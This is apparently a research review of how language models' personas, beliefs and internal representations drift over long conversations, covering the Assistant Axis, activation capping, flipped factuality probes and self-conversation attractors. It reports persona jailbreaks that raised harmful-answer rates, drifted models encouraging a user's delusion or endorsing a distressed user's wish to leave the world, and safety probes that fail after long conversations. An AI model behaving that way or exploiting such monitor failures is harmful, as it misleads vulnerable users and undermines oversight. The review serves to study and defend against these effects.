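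The model's position on the axis after the first turn correlated with the rate of harmful answers in the second at $r = 0.39$ to $0.52$, and so explained between 15% and 27% of the variation. The role also matters, since the "demon" gave more harmful answers than the "angel" even though the two are about equally far from the Assistant. Openings that left the model near the Assistant end very rarely led to harm, so a position near that end is a better sign of safety than a position far from it is of danger.

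The first turn matters most for the report's central question. A single role instruction was enough to spread the models along the axis, so a model can reach a low projection without a long conversation. The harmful behaviour can also appear without one, since jailbreaks that assign a persona in a single system prompt raised the rate of harmful answers in the three models from at most 4.5% to at least 65.3%. But these tests compare positions on only one axis.

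In *Many Are My Names*, Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues (2026) studied Gemma-3-4B with a sparse autoencoder. This tool rewrites an activation as a sum of a few learned directions, called features. They found two features that distinguished a model speaking as a character from one answering as the Assistant. Suppressing these features made a character sound like the Assistant trying to play a part. They call the state that underlies speaking as a character Immersive Simulation Mode.

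The second of these features was active in nearly all stories and most role-play, but also in 4.3% of answers to emotional messages that asked for neither, and in 23% when the user expressed stress. Some of those answers contained stage directions and theatrical language, and suppressing the features made the model answer normally again. So a single message can activate some of the features involved in role-play, though more weakly. When the second feature was active, its average peak was 68 in default answers, compared with 202 to 341 for the four assigned characters.

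Danilov and colleagues also ran longer conversations with emotional users. Gemma entered the immersive state immediately, while Llama-3.1-8B drifted into it over several turns. Whether a state builds up gradually may therefore depend on the model as much as on the conversation. The researchers relate the immersive state to movement along the Assistant Axis and suspect it contributes to emotional instability in Gemma models.

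### Back to the default

Long conversations can also move a model towards its default persona. Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues (2025), in *Persistent Personas?*, assigned eight fictional characters, including HAL 9000 and the vampire Lestat, to seven models and held dialogues of more than 100 rounds. Some dialogues were interviews with the character, and others were series of tasks that real users had given to chatbots, such as planning a trip to Lyon. The longest ran to between 60,000 and 110,000 tokens, depending on the model, well within the context limits.

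Researchers cut each dialogue at ten points, including one before the first round, and added the same test questions after each cut. As the dialogues got longer, the models stayed in character less well, and their answers to a personality test became more like the same models' answers without a persona. This drift was larger in the task dialogues. Having a persona also made the models more compliant with unsafe requests at first, but that effect wore off and they refused more of them.

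This experiment measured only outputs, but its comparisons are unusually clear. The model shows the persona strongly when the history is empty, but a long dialogue shifts it back toward how it behaves without a persona instruction.

One of Lu and colleagues' case studies shows the same thing in the activations. The user jailbroke Qwen by telling it to play a broker of illegal financial information, and the projection fell as Qwen began to comply. The user then asked practical questions, such as how a hobby trader should do research. Although Qwen's earlier unethical answers were still in the context, the projection rose back to the normal range, and Qwen refused a request about a fake passport in half of the repeated runs.

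Values that a prompt assigns can fade too. *VALUEFLOW* (2026) instructed models in the first of 100 turns to express strong benevolence or its opposite. Both effects faded towards neutral, the negative one slightly faster. In *Model vs. User* (2026), which gave no instruction about values, the assistant expressed a value strongly in its first answer and then settled at a milder level, closer to the user's.

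*The Failure Happens Before the Drift* (2026) found that simulated people with assigned value profiles rarely changed position between their first two conversations and their whole history. Even Gemma-4-E4B, the model with the highest rate, drifted for only 6.4% of them by the stricter criterion. But the models frequently placed people in a different category from their assigned profile, most often shifting them towards values concerned with survival. A study that measures drift only from the first conversations onwards can miss an error present from the start.

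These results suggest that the direction of drift depends largely on the subject of the conversation. Ordinary tasks pull a model towards its default persona, while emotional and philosophical talk pulls it away. Models may still drift while coding if they work alone for thousands of steps, since *ContextEcho* (2026) found drift in long coding-agent sessions relative to a filler control.

### Beliefs and actions

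A model can keep its assistant persona and still change its opinions. In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked models the same questions before and after four activities: debate and one-sided persuasion about safety and moral dilemmas, and reading and web research about politics, with up to 80,000 words of source text. They also measured behaviour by giving the models tasks in which choosing a particular action or tool implied a position.

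| Activity | GPT-5, stated belief | GPT-5, behaviour | Claude Sonnet 4, stated belief | Claude Sonnet 4, behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | 54.7% | 40.6% | 24.9% | 40.0% |
| Persuasion with information | 72.7% | 43.3% | 27.2% | 37.8% |
| Reading | 13.5% | 10.1% | 18.4% | 17.8% |
| Research | 1.7% | 9.9% | 10.6% | 14.9% |

The percentages give the share of positions that shifted. Among the six models in the reading test, Grok 4 changed its stated beliefs most often, at 27.2%. The safety questions were ones on which two models had initially disagreed, and answers to such contested questions may vary between runs even without new context. The debate and persuasion percentages are therefore likely to be higher than they would be for a random set of questions.

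In the persuasion experiment, stated beliefs shifted early, but behaviour kept changing as the conversation grew from two rounds to ten. A tester who asked only for the model's opinion might conclude that the model had settled while its actions were still changing. Geng and colleagues did not measure activations, so they cannot tell whether the changes in stated belief and behaviour have the same internal cause.

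The researchers did try something close to a short-prompt control. For each political question, they gave the models only the sentences from the reading that were most similar to it in meaning. They conclude that these excerpts did not cause the same degree of change, and that the text's overall framing matters more than specific information.

Their figures for Grok 4 only partly support this. On the selected topics, conservative books shifted 90.0% of its positions, while ten sentences from them shifted 76.7% and 50 sentences shifted 90.0%. Excerpts from progressive books worked less well. The samples are small, but in at least one case a short text had nearly the same effect as a long one. Surprisingly, the opposite test, blacking out the most relevant sentences, often left the shift about as large as before. The books evidently contain many passages that can each have much the same effect.

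### Does drift level off?

Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025) argue in *Drift No More?* that drift settles at a stable level. In one test, models had to rewrite a passage for eight turns under fixed rules, such as three bullet points and an academic tone, while the user asked for an increasingly informal style. The researchers measured the difference between each model's next-token probabilities and GPT-4.1's as a KL divergence $D$, which is zero when the two distributions are identical.

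The divergence went up and down without growing steadily. Dongre and colleagues then fitted a line to the change from each turn to the next:

$$D_{t+1} - D_t = a + bD_t + \text{noise}$$

They interpret a negative slope $b$ as a restoring force that pulls the model back when it drifts too far. They call the point where the expected change is zero, $D^* = -a/b$, the equilibrium.

Moving $D_t$ to the right-hand side gives $D_{t+1} = a + (1+b)D_t + \text{noise}$, where $1+b$ is the fraction of the current divergence that carries over to the next turn.

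| Model and condition | Slope $b$ | Carry-over $1+b$ | Estimated equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | −0.957 | 0.043 | 1.8 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | −1.049 | −0.049 | 14.8 |
| Llama-3.1-70B with reminders | −1.007 | −0.007 | 15.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −1.432 | −0.432 | 20.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B with reminders | −2.444 | −1.444 | 17.6 |

For GPT-4.1 and the 70B model, almost nothing carries over from one turn to the next. The slope would also be −1 if the turns were independent, so the fit is not evidence of a restoring force. The last row contradicts the theory, because a carry-over of −1.444 would make deviations swing back and forth and grow by 44% each turn. The estimates are probably very noisy, since an eight-turn conversation has only seven changes.

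Still, the absence of carry-over agrees with Lu and colleagues' finding about the latest message, despite a different measure and task. Neither study went beyond 15 turns, whereas personas in Luz de Araujo and colleagues' dialogues kept fading over dozens of rounds. Stability early in a conversation is therefore weak evidence of stability at the hundredth turn.

In a second test, the models played customers of a shop or an airline. Reminders of the original goal lowered their average divergence by 6% to 12% and raised the scores a judge model gave them by 16% to 27%. In the rewriting task, however, the 70B model's estimated equilibrium rose slightly with reminders.

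### Activation capping

Lu and colleagues tried to stabilise the persona from inside the network. Their method, activation capping, leaves an activation alone while its projection onto the Assistant Axis is high enough and corrects it when the projection falls below a threshold $\tau$:

$$h \leftarrow h - v \cdot \min(h \cdot v - \tau,\ 0)$$

Here $h$ is the activation and $v$ is the axis, scaled to length one. Suppose $v = (1, 0)$ and $\tau = 2$. For $h = (5, 4)$, the projection is 5 and the minimum of $5 - 2$ and 0 is 0, so $h$ does not change. For $h = (-1, 4)$, the projection is −1 and the minimum of $-1 - 2$ and 0 is −3, so the formula adds 3 to the first coordinate and gives $(2, 4)$. The second coordinate, which stands for everything else the activation represents, does not change.

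Lu and colleagues set the threshold at the 25th percentile of the projections from their role experiments. They report that the average default answer is also near that value, which is odd because the default persona is near the top of the axis. They may have counted percentiles from the top. Capping a single layer had too little effect, so they capped 8 of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80.

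Capping reduced the rate of harmful answers to persona jailbreaks by nearly 60% without lowering overall performance on four tests of instruction following, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence. If the rate without capping was between 65.3% and 88.5%, the range for the three models, about 26% to 35% of answers would still be harmful.

The evidence on long conversations consists of case studies. Lu and colleagues replayed several conversations in which the model had drifted, using the same user messages but with capping. Qwen no longer encouraged the user who believed they had awakened it. In another conversation, Llama had endorsed a distressed user's wish to leave the world behind, but with capping it identified the signs of a crisis and suggested contact with other people. Because the user's messages were identical, the difference must come from the capping and from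 the model's own altered replies. The model's position on the axis was therefore a cause of the harmful answers in these cases, even if the user's messages moved it there.

A real user would have answered the altered replies differently, so the replays do not show how such conversations would develop. Like steering, capping requires access to the model's internals. Lu and colleagues report the reduction only for Qwen and Llama, neither of which used extended reasoning in these tests.

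## Replaying conversations the model did not write

When Lu and colleagues replayed drifted conversations, they kept the user's messages and let the model write new answers. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, replayed both sides, giving Google's Gemma 3 27B transcripts in which another model had written the assistant's answers. They compared the effect on Gemma's activations with that of a conversation Gemma had taken part in, which is one of the most direct tests of whether it matters that the model wrote the text.

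The experiment can show whether different text, from a different writer, changes Gemma's activations in the same way as Gemma's own conversation. An exact copy of that conversation would produce the same activations, because the tokens determine them.

### A direction for factuality

Lampinen and colleagues used two kinds of yes/no question. Generic questions, such as "Can sound travel through the vacuum of space?", should have the same answer in any context. The others concern the topic of a conversation, such as "Do you experience qualia?" (qualia are subjective experiences). "Yes" and "no" are correct equally often, because otherwise a direction that only separates the two words could be mistaken for one that represents factuality.

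They ran Gemma on each question twice, once with "Yes" as the assistant's reply and once with "No", and recorded the activation at that word. A logistic regression on 90% of the generic questions then learned to predict whether the reply was factual. Its score $\phi(q, a)$ for answer $a$ to question $q$ is high when the activation lies on the factual side. The margin adds up the differences between correct answers $a^+$ and wrong answers $a^-$:

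$$\text{margin} = \sum_i \left[\phi(q_i, a_i^+) - \phi(q_i, a_i^-)\right]$$

Here is how it works for two invented questions about chakras, the energy centres of the body in some Indian religious traditions.

| Question (correct answer) | Correct and wrong score before the conversation | Difference | Correct and wrong score after it | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can doctors see chakras on an X-ray? (No) | 3, −2 | 5 | −1, 2 | −3 |
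| Did the idea of chakras originate in India? (Yes) | 2, −1 | 3 | 1, 0 | 1 |
| Margin | | 8 | | −2 |

The margin turns negative even though the second question's answers are still in the right order, so a negative margin doesn't mean that every question has flipped. A shift that lowers all the scores equally does not change the margin.

### Opposite day

Lampinen and colleagues fitted the direction on questions with no conversation before them, then tested it after a 74-word prompt with three turns. In the prompt, the user says it is opposite day and asks for the opposite of every real answer. Two examples follow. In one, the assistant says all the Fortune 500 companies are in Antarctica.

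The announcement weakened the separation between true and false answers, and the examples reversed it. A direction for ethics, fitted the same way, also flipped. Gemma's accuracy on generic questions fell from 99.0% to 11.8%, so its answers were following the prompt.

A direction that flips under an opposite-day prompt is a poor measure of factuality. Lampinen and colleagues suspect that it tracks which answer the model treats as the correct one to give, which is normally the true one. They refitted the regression on generic questions with and without the opposite-day prompt, labelling answers by the actual facts in both cases. The new direction therefore had to separate true from false even when the context called for false answers. The margins below all use this more robust direction.

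### Chakras and consciousness

One of the replayed conversations was a published exchange about a model's consciousness. The other was a script written by a language model, in which the assistant first describes the spiritual power of chakras and ends by calling itself a god. In both, the margin for generic questions stayed roughly the same, while the margin for questions about the topic became negative. The reversal appeared in most layers from about a third of the way through the network onward, where factuality first becomes readable.

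Gemma's answers changed too:

| Questions | No conversation | After opposite day | After the consciousness conversation | After the chakra conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99.0% | 11.8% | 95.0% | 95.0% |
| Facts about the model itself | 90.0% | 26.7% | 86.7% | 63.3% |
| Consciousness | 86.4% | 45.5% | 36.4% | – |
| Chakras | 77.8% | – | – | 0% |

The chakra result is stronger than the consciousness result, because a score of 0% on a balanced set of questions is unlikely to occur by chance. The consciousness percentages are consistent with a set of only 22 questions. If so, 36.4% is 8 correct answers, and random guessing would score that low or lower about one time in seven. The answers counted as correct are also debatable, since they assume that a language model has no experiences.

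The conversations also affected some generic knowledge. After the chakra conversation, Gemma answered only 63.3% of the questions about itself correctly, perhaps because the assistant had just claimed to be a god. How far a conversation's effects spread seems to depend on which facts conflict with what the assistant has said.

The 12-billion-parameter Gemma model showed similar but weaker changes, and the 4-billion model showed little change, possibly because it makes less use of its context. Lampinen and colleagues reproduced the opposite-day result in Qwen3 14B but couldn't test the conversations on it, because it got only 52.2% of the consciousness questions right to begin with. The evidence from full conversations therefore comes from one model family.

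### Gemma's own conversation

For the on-policy comparison, Lampinen and colleagues sent Gemma the user's messages from the consciousness conversation and let it write its own replies. They changed the messages only where Gemma's replies required it. The margin for consciousness questions flipped much as it had in the replay.

This comparison is qualitative and covers a single conversation. It shows that Gemma can reach the flipped state when it writes its own answers and also when it is given answers it didn't write. It cannot rule out a moderate difference in the size of the effect between the two cases. It also doesn't show how often Gemma would reach that state with ordinary users, because the researchers took these messages from a conversation they already knew had the effect.

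Another script suggests that the assistant's current role matters more than who wrote the text. In it, two copies of a model argue about whether they are conscious, and the margin swings depending on which side Gemma is playing. All the earlier messages remain in the context, so the amount of text accumulated for one position can't explain the swings. Adding one exchange also partly undid the chakra effect. The user reveals that the conversation was an evaluation and asks for a review, and the assistant criticises its earlier answers. This raised the margin substantially but did not make it reliably positive.

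Stories changed the factuality margin much less than conversations did. Lampinen and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 write two science fiction stories and placed each in the assistant's reply to a request for a story. One about a civilisation inside the sun barely changed the margin, and one about a language model with Gemma's name that becomes conscious changed it somewhat more. The stories and the replayed answers both appear in assistant messages, so the role markers cannot explain the difference from conversations. In the stories, however, the assistant is not speaking for itself. Two stories are a small sample, and a single long reply also differs from a conversation in other ways.

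### Traces of the writer

Other activations do depend on whose text the model is reading. Asvin G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, had five chat models answer the same 20 questions and then ran each model on everyone's answers. They measured the entropy of the next-token distribution,

$$H = -\sum_v p_v \log p_v$$

where $p_v$ is the probability of vocabulary entry $v$. Entropy is low when the model is nearly certain what comes next. Each of the five models had its lowest entropy on its own answers, so the result is not due to one model writing especially predictable prose. The advantage was close to zero in models of about 2 billion parameters and largest in those of about 70 billion.

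Asvin G. and Lindsey also studied a chat model's activations while it processed conversations in one fixed format, with assistant turns either from the model itself or from a much smaller Qwen model. They found the directions that track entropy and surprise (how unlikely the latest token was under the model's previous prediction). The directions for the model's own text were nearly at right angles to those for the Qwen model's text.

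The two kinds of text consist of different tokens, and the model may respond to style or to how well the text matches its predictions. The result doesn't contradict Lampinen and colleagues, who measured a different direction. A replayed script could reverse the factuality margin as much as Gemma's own conversation does and still leave Gemma's next-word predictions less certain.

This difference can affect behaviour. Steering towards high surprise raised the entropy of the output, and steering towards low surprise lowered it. Asvin G. and Lindsey warn that a model continuing from inserted text is in an unfamiliar state and may not behave as it naturally would. A replay is therefore better evidence about the factuality direction than about what the model would go on to write.

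### Playing a role or changing a belief

Lampinen and colleagues interpret the flips as role-play. They think activations at the answer reflect what is true for the character the model is currently playing, while the model's knowledge about the world stays much the same. The swings during the argument and the stability of general facts support this interpretation. Alternatively, the conversation may change what the model itself treats as true.

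The two readings can overlap. A model could update its estimate of which persona is answering, as in Bigelow and colleagues' formula, without changing any estimate about chakras.

If the model's view of chakras had changed, we would expect it to defend the new view and use it in other reasoning. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (Sturgeon, Africa and Black, 2026) tested this with 15 historical personas, including Darwin. It used false claims that the person would have believed, such as that a "luminiferous aether" carries light waves. With a persona in the system prompt, Llama 3.3 70B identified as the character every time it was asked who it was. But a probe trained on ordinary true and false statements found little change in how the model represented the false claims. Adding up to 32 biographical questions and answers to the context also had little effect on the probe's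 results.

Even after fine-tuning on 300 examples of the character's speech, the model was only weakly committed to the character's false claims. It defended them 14.2% of the time when challenged and reasoned consistently from them in 34.5% of tests. It often withdrew a claim while staying in character.

These results favour role-play, but they make the reversal in Gemma harder to explain, because a probe whose output doesn't change during role-play should not have reversed there. The results may differ because the assistant in the chakra script has already made claims like the ones in the questions, whereas a biography establishes who the character is but need not mention the aether. The difference is probably not due to where the activations were read. Lampinen and colleagues read them from the assistant's answer and Sturgeon and colleagues from statements in the user's message, but Sturgeon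 and colleagues got similar results with the statements in the assistant's turn. Running both probes on the chakra conversation would help to settle why the results differ.

A third possibility is that such probes partly track which answer the model keeps giving. *Not One Belief* (Tran, 2026) trained a probe on whether Qwen2.5-7B's first answers to short questions were correct, and reused it unchanged on the second turn. When the user asked again and the model kept a wrong answer, the probe's score rose on 79 of 80 questions. The pattern did not hold on new questions in four other models, so it is a reason for caution rather than a general finding.

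If the role-play reading is right, a one-line instruction to play a spiritual teacher who believes in chakras might also flip the robust direction. Lampinen and colleagues did not report such a test, but a single role instruction was enough to move models along the Assistant Axis. Until someone runs the test, the flipped margin is not evidence of a region that only long conversations reach.

The distinction matters little to a user who asks Gemma about chakras at the end of that conversation, because the answers are wrong either way. It matters more for fixing the problem, since a change of role should be easier to reverse than a change in what the model represents as true.

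### New relations between familiar words

In the examples so far, the answers moved along fixed directions, but a context can also change how the activations for different words relate to each other. In *ICLR: In-Context Learning of Representations*, Park, Lee and colleagues (2025) placed unrelated words such as "apple", "bird" and "sand" at random on a square grid. They took a random walk between neighbouring words and gave Llama-3.1-8B the resulting list of words, but not the grid.

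To see whether the model had picked up the layout, Park and colleagues averaged each word's activations over the latest 50 tokens. They then measured the Dirichlet energy, the total squared distance between neighbours:

$$E = \sum_{i,j\ \text{neighbours}} \lVert h_i - h_j \rVert^2$$

where $h_i$ is the average activation for word $i$. Suppose the layout is a line, apple–car–bird, and each activation is a single number. If the values are 0, 5 and 1, the energy is $25 + 16 = 41$. If they become 0, 1 and 2, it is $1 + 1 = 2$. The energy would also be low if all the words had the same activation, but the words stayed distinct.

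As the list got longer, the energy fell, and the two main directions of variation came to show the grid. Shortly after the energy reached its minimum, the model began to get much better at choosing a valid next word. This took more context for larger grids. A handful of examples was not enough, unlike in the opposite-day experiment.

Old meanings can persist alongside new ones. When Park and colleagues arranged the days of the week in a scrambled ring, the two main directions in the activations still showed the ordinary Monday-to-Sunday order, and the scrambled ring appeared in the third and fourth. With enough context, the model still followed the scrambled order. In *Belief or Circuitry?* (2026), Kowalyshyn, Duggan and colleagues mixed walks from two competing layouts and found both layouts in the activations at once, in separate sets of directions. Their interventions suggest the model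 both infers the overall structure and copies transitions it has seen.

Models can't always make much use of the new geometry. In *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026) placed the walk either in the assistant's reply or in a user message. The geometry formed about equally well in both cases. Three Gemma 3 models and OLMo 2 13B reliably continued the walk when it was in the reply, but struggled when it was in the user's message and they had to give the next word in their answer. A structure that researchers can read from the activations may therefore have little effect a few tokens later.

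In a harder task, the models had to use the layout to work out a rule, such as moving two steps down, from examples. Their accuracy was around 40% at best on a small grid. When Lepori and colleagues replaced the long walk with a short list of each word's coordinates, some models got more than 75% right. The comparison covers only accuracy, so the list may not have produced the same arrangement of activations as the walk.

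There is also evidence that activations change more generally as a text gets longer. In *Priors in Time*, Lubana, Rager and colleagues (2025) estimated how many independent dimensions they needed to describe two pretrained models' activations at each position in ordinary text. The number rose steadily with position. We would expect this if later activations spread into parts of the space that early ones do not use, but it doesn't show that the model behaves differently late in a text.

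These changes are a problem for sparse autoencoders, which Danilov and colleagues used to find the role-play features. Lubana and colleagues show that the standard training method assumes that features are independent across tokens and that every token needs about the same number of them. But in real text, the activations of the previous 500 tokens could account for up to 80% of the variance in an activation. Their alternative splits each activation into a part that is predictable from the context and a part that is new. Lampinen and colleagues' results also raise the problem that a feature that means "factual" at the first turn may not mean the same thing at the tenth.

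### Probes and steering late in a conversation

If a company used a factuality probe to interrupt a chatbot whenever it said something false, then after the chakra conversation the probe would tend to let false answers through and stop true ones. Even the robust direction would fail this way, though it was trained on two very different contexts. Lampinen and colleagues also tried a method that finds a truth-like direction without labels. After a conversation, it often did worse than chance on general facts too.

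A probe trained only on short prompts can still work on long ones. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) reports a test error of 2.53% for one such probe and 2.38% for a probe of a different design trained on long contexts, which cost 22 times as much to train. Better design can evidently solve much of the problem of length, but a probe with a low average error may still fail in a conversation that reverses the meaning of its signal.

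Steering can fail in a similar way. Lampinen and colleagues fitted another direction at the token just before the answer, where a change can still affect the answer. Steering along this direction made Gemma more likely to answer "yes" to questions about chakras when there was no earlier conversation, but less likely after the chakra conversation. For questions about consciousness, steering had a similar effect before and after the conversation. A developer who tests an intervention in one long conversation therefore can't assume it will work in another.

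The steering experiment does not show that the original factuality direction influences Gemma's answers. Lampinen and colleagues measured that direction at the word "Yes" or "No", when the answer is already in the context. They also note that asking a question may change the role the model is playing, and that they tested only a few conversations because each needs its own set of questions. They have not identified the mechanism behind the flips.

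## Models talking to copies of themselves

When two copies of one model talk to each other, nearly all of the context is model output, whereas in a replay researchers supply text that the model did not write. No human adds anything after a short opening. Each copy receives its own messages in the assistant's role and the other copy's messages in the user's role. The copies therefore process the same words with different role markers, so their activations differ even though their weights are identical.

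Some of these conversations end in much the same way time after time. Researchers describe this in terms of dynamical systems, the mathematics of processes that repeatedly apply a rule to the previous result.

### States, rules and attractors

A dynamical system has a state and an update rule that turns each state into the next. Suppose the state is a single number and the rule is

$$x_{t+1} = x_t^2 + c$$

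If the rule $x \to x^2 + c$ is applied repeatedly with $c = 0$, starting at 0.5, the values are 0.25, 0.0625, 0.0039 and so on towards 0. The number 0 is a fixed point because the rule turns it into itself. With $c = -1$, the same start gives −0.75, −0.44, −0.81, −0.35, −0.88, and the values eventually alternate between −1 and 0, a two-step cycle. An attractor is a state, or a set of states, that the system approaches from nearby starting points. Its basin is the set of starting points that lead to it. For $c = -1$, nearly every number between −1.6 and 1.6 is in the cycle's basin, but 2 is outside it because it leads to 3, 8, 63 and ever larger numbers.

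For a conversation, the state is the context $c_t$, and the rule appends a message $m_t$ that the model draws from its own distribution:

$$c_{t+1} = (c_t, m_t), \qquad m_t \sim P(\cdot \mid c_t)$$

The context gets longer with every message, so it can never return to an earlier value, and the conversation has no fixed points or cycles in the strict sense. To say that a conversation has an attractor is to make a claim about some summary of it, such as its topic or style. Because the model samples its messages at random, even the summary can at best stay within a region.

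### Paraphrasing in circles

In *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) had models paraphrase a sentence, then paraphrase the result, for 15 rounds. This loop is closer to the mathematics of attractors than one that keeps the old text, because its state is just the current sentence $T_i$. In one example about the US Senate, the filibuster is a "safeguard" in GPT-4o-mini's seventh version, a "protection" in the eighth and a "safeguard" again in the ninth, which is almost identical to the seventh.

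To measure the pattern, they compared each version with the one two rounds earlier:

$$\tau = 1 - \bar{d}, \qquad \bar{d} = \frac{d(T_1, T_3) + d(T_2, T_4) + \dots + d(T_{M-2}, T_M)}{M-2}$$

Here $M$ is the number of rounds and $d$ is the share of the text that must change to turn one version into the other. A perfect two-step cycle gives $\tau = 1$. On English sentences, $\tau$ was 0.60 for Llama-3-70B, 0.81 for GPT-4o and 0.86 for Qwen2.5-7B. A sentence that stopped changing would also give $\tau = 1$, but the even-numbered and odd-numbered versions formed two separate groups.

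If the model always gave the same paraphrase of the same sentence, and sentences had a maximum length, it would eventually have to repeat itself. That doesn't explain why the cycle has only two steps and appears within a few rounds. Wang and colleagues point out that a sentence is a good paraphrase of its paraphrase, so the easiest way to reword the current version is to go back to the previous one. A further experiment supports this explanation, because the cycle grew to three steps when the model also saw the previous version and had to write something different from both.

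The two-step cycle persisted when sampling was more random, when the prompt switched randomly among four options, and even when four models took turns, which suggests that different models tend to produce the same wordings. Swapping words in 5% of the text after each round weakened the cycle, lowering $\tau$ from 0.77 to 0.62.

In the basic loop, each context contains only an instruction and the current text. A user could type any of them and produce exactly the same activations, but the model's own output makes a few of these contexts far more likely.

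### "Spiritual bliss"

In May 2025, Anthropic described a stranger end state in its system card for Claude Opus 4, the report of test results published with the model. Its researchers connected two copies and gave them minimal prompts such as "You have complete freedom". In 90% to 100% of the conversations, the copies soon began to discuss consciousness or the nature of their own existence. They then moved on to profuse thanks and spiritual or poetic language. By 30 turns, most conversations had reached themes such as cosmic unity, often with Sanskrit words, strings of emoji or nearly empty messages.

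Anthropic counted words in 200 conversations of 30 turns each. "Consciousness" appeared in all of them, an average of 96 times per conversation, and "eternal" in 99.5%. A spiral emoji appeared in only 16.5%, but 2,725 times in one of them.

Ko and Geiping (2026) write in *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* that more than 90% of conversations go through all the phases, but Anthropic gives that figure only for the share that discuss consciousness.

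The pattern also appeared without a second copy. In automated safety tests, an auditor gave Claude Opus 4 specific tasks or roles, some of them harmful, and the model reached the spiritual state within 50 turns in about 13% of these interactions. One such interaction began with plans for a network of darknet sites and ended with fragments of Zen Buddhism. Anthropic says it did not train the model to do this and saw no other comparable state.

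When the copies could end the conversation, they did so after about seven turns. By then they had usually discussed consciousness and thanked each other, but had not reached the emoji and silence. The last phase may therefore occur partly because the copies had to keep replying after they had said goodbye. Anthropic did not test this separately.

### Amplifying a small bias

In *The Claude Bliss Attractor*, the blogger Scott Alexander (2025) proposes that Claude has a slight tendency to talk about consciousness and bliss, and that this tendency grows as the model builds on its own output. He compares it to an image generator that repeatedly redraws its own picture, until a barely visible preference for diversity eventually produces a caricature.

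A simple model shows what this explanation requires. Let $b_t$ be the amount of spiritual content in message $t$, $k$ the fraction of it that carries over into the reply, and $\varepsilon$ the small amount that the model adds each time:

$$b_{t+1} = k\,b_t + \varepsilon$$

With $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and $k = 0.5$, the content levels off at $\varepsilon/(1-k) = 0.2$, so the bias stays small. With $k = 0.9$, it levels off at 1, ten times the original bias. If $k$ is above 1, the content grows until something outside the formula limits it.

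Conversations between copies could well have a high $k$. Lu and colleagues found that a user's latest message largely predicts where the model's answer lies on the Assistant Axis. A human can change the subject at any point, but a copy writes its message from almost the same context as the model, so whatever moved the model in one turn is likely to recur in the next.

Someone could test the explanation directly by making one message slightly more spiritual and measuring how much the reply changes. Anthropic's account describes the phases but includes no such experiment. Ko and Geiping mention this explanation as a possible mechanism and call the phenomenon poorly understood.

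Their own results count against amplification as a general rule. When two copies discussed a topic without assigned positions, the opinions they reported levelled off at a value typical of the model instead of becoming more extreme. The formula allows for this if $k$ is below 1 for opinions, but the explanation then needs a reason why $k$ should be higher for spiritual talk, and so far it lacks one.

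### Debates on twenty topics

Ko and Geiping tested whether conversations between copies of a model end in a region typical of that model, whatever the topic. They ran 20-turn debates on 20 subjects, including zoos, school uniforms and the death penalty. They used a system prompt to instruct one copy to support a statement and the other to oppose it. To save money, they limited Claude Opus 4.5's debates to 10 turns.

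The "latent space" in which Ko and Geiping tracked the debates contains embeddings of the messages, not the debating models' activations. A separate, much smaller model called SBERT converted each finished message into an embedding of 384 numbers. Ko and Geiping then subtracted the average for the topic, so that a debate about zoos could be compared with one about tuition fees. Two messages with similar wording would lie close together in this space even if they came from very different internal states.

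For each model, they compared the final messages with those of the nearest other model. Let $W(A)$ be the average squared distance of model $A$'s endpoints from their centre $\mu_A$, and $d^2(A,B)$ the average squared distance between an endpoint of $A$ and one of $B$. The basin separation score is

$$S(A) = \frac{\min_{B} d^2(A,B)}{W(A)}$$

| Model | Separation score | Spread across topics, last turn relative to first | Average pull towards the partner |
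|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Flash | 4.08 | 0.60 | 0.54 |
| Qwen 3.5 | 2.39 | 0.87 | 0.36 |
| Claude Haiku | 2.31 | 1.49 | 0.27 |
| GPT-4o mini | 2.05 | 0.63 | 0.44 |
| Claude Opus | 1.84 | 2.59 | – |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 1.81 | 1.31 | 0.67 |
| Grok 4.1 | 1.55 | 1.48 | 0.52 |
| Nemotron | 1.50 | 1.51 | 0.59 |

Ko and Geiping take a score above 1 as evidence that a model's endpoints are separate from those of its nearest neighbour. But the score can't fall below 1. Multiplying out the squares gives

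$$d^2(A,B) = W(A) + W(B) + \lVert \mu_A - \mu_B \rVert^2$$

so $S(A)$ equals 1 plus something that is never negative. Suppose two models both have endpoints at −1 and 1 on a line. They overlap completely, yet $W = 1$, the four squared distances are 0, 4, 4 and 0, and the score is 2. Even Gemini Flash's 4.08 comes mostly from the spread of the two groups, and the distance between their centres contributes only about 1.1.

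Other measurements give better evidence of separation. Ko and Geiping calculated silhouette scores for the endpoints in a two-dimensional projection. These scores run from −1 to 1 and are high when points lie closer to their own group than to others. Grouping the endpoints by model gave 0.066 and grouping them by topic gave −0.032, so the model matters more than the topic, but the groups are loose. The pattern persisted when the researchers gave both copies the neutral role of "discussant", repeated selected debates with three random seeds, or used a different embedding model.

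An attractor should also bring different starting points closer together. For Gemini Flash, Qwen 3.5 and GPT-4o mini, messages on different topics ended up closer to one another than they had been at the first turn. For the other five models, they ended up further apart, so the term "attractor" fits those debates only loosely. Ko and Geiping describe the regions as broad and "attractor-like".

The tone of the debates changed more uniformly. A judge model scored how much each message agreed with the previous one on a scale from −1 to 1, and the average rose from 0.28 in the first turns to 0.69 in the last. Rebuttals became rarer and the language more positive, despite the opposing roles. This resembles the mutual thanks in the Claude conversations, but the debates did not become mystical.

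### Unequal pull

Ko and Geiping also paired different models. They measured how far model $A$'s endpoint $m$ moved from its usual place $s_A$, where it ends up when it talks to itself, towards its partner's usual place $s_B$:

$$\alpha = \frac{(m - s_A)\cdot(s_B - s_A)}{\lVert s_B - s_A \rVert^2}$$

A value of 0 means the model did not move toward its partner, and 1 means it moved the whole way. The last column of the table gives each model's average. Claude Haiku moved least, and its partners picked up its habit of commenting on the conversation itself. GPT-4.1 nano moved most, but its only partner in the results was GPT-4o mini, so its average is weak evidence of how it would respond to other models.

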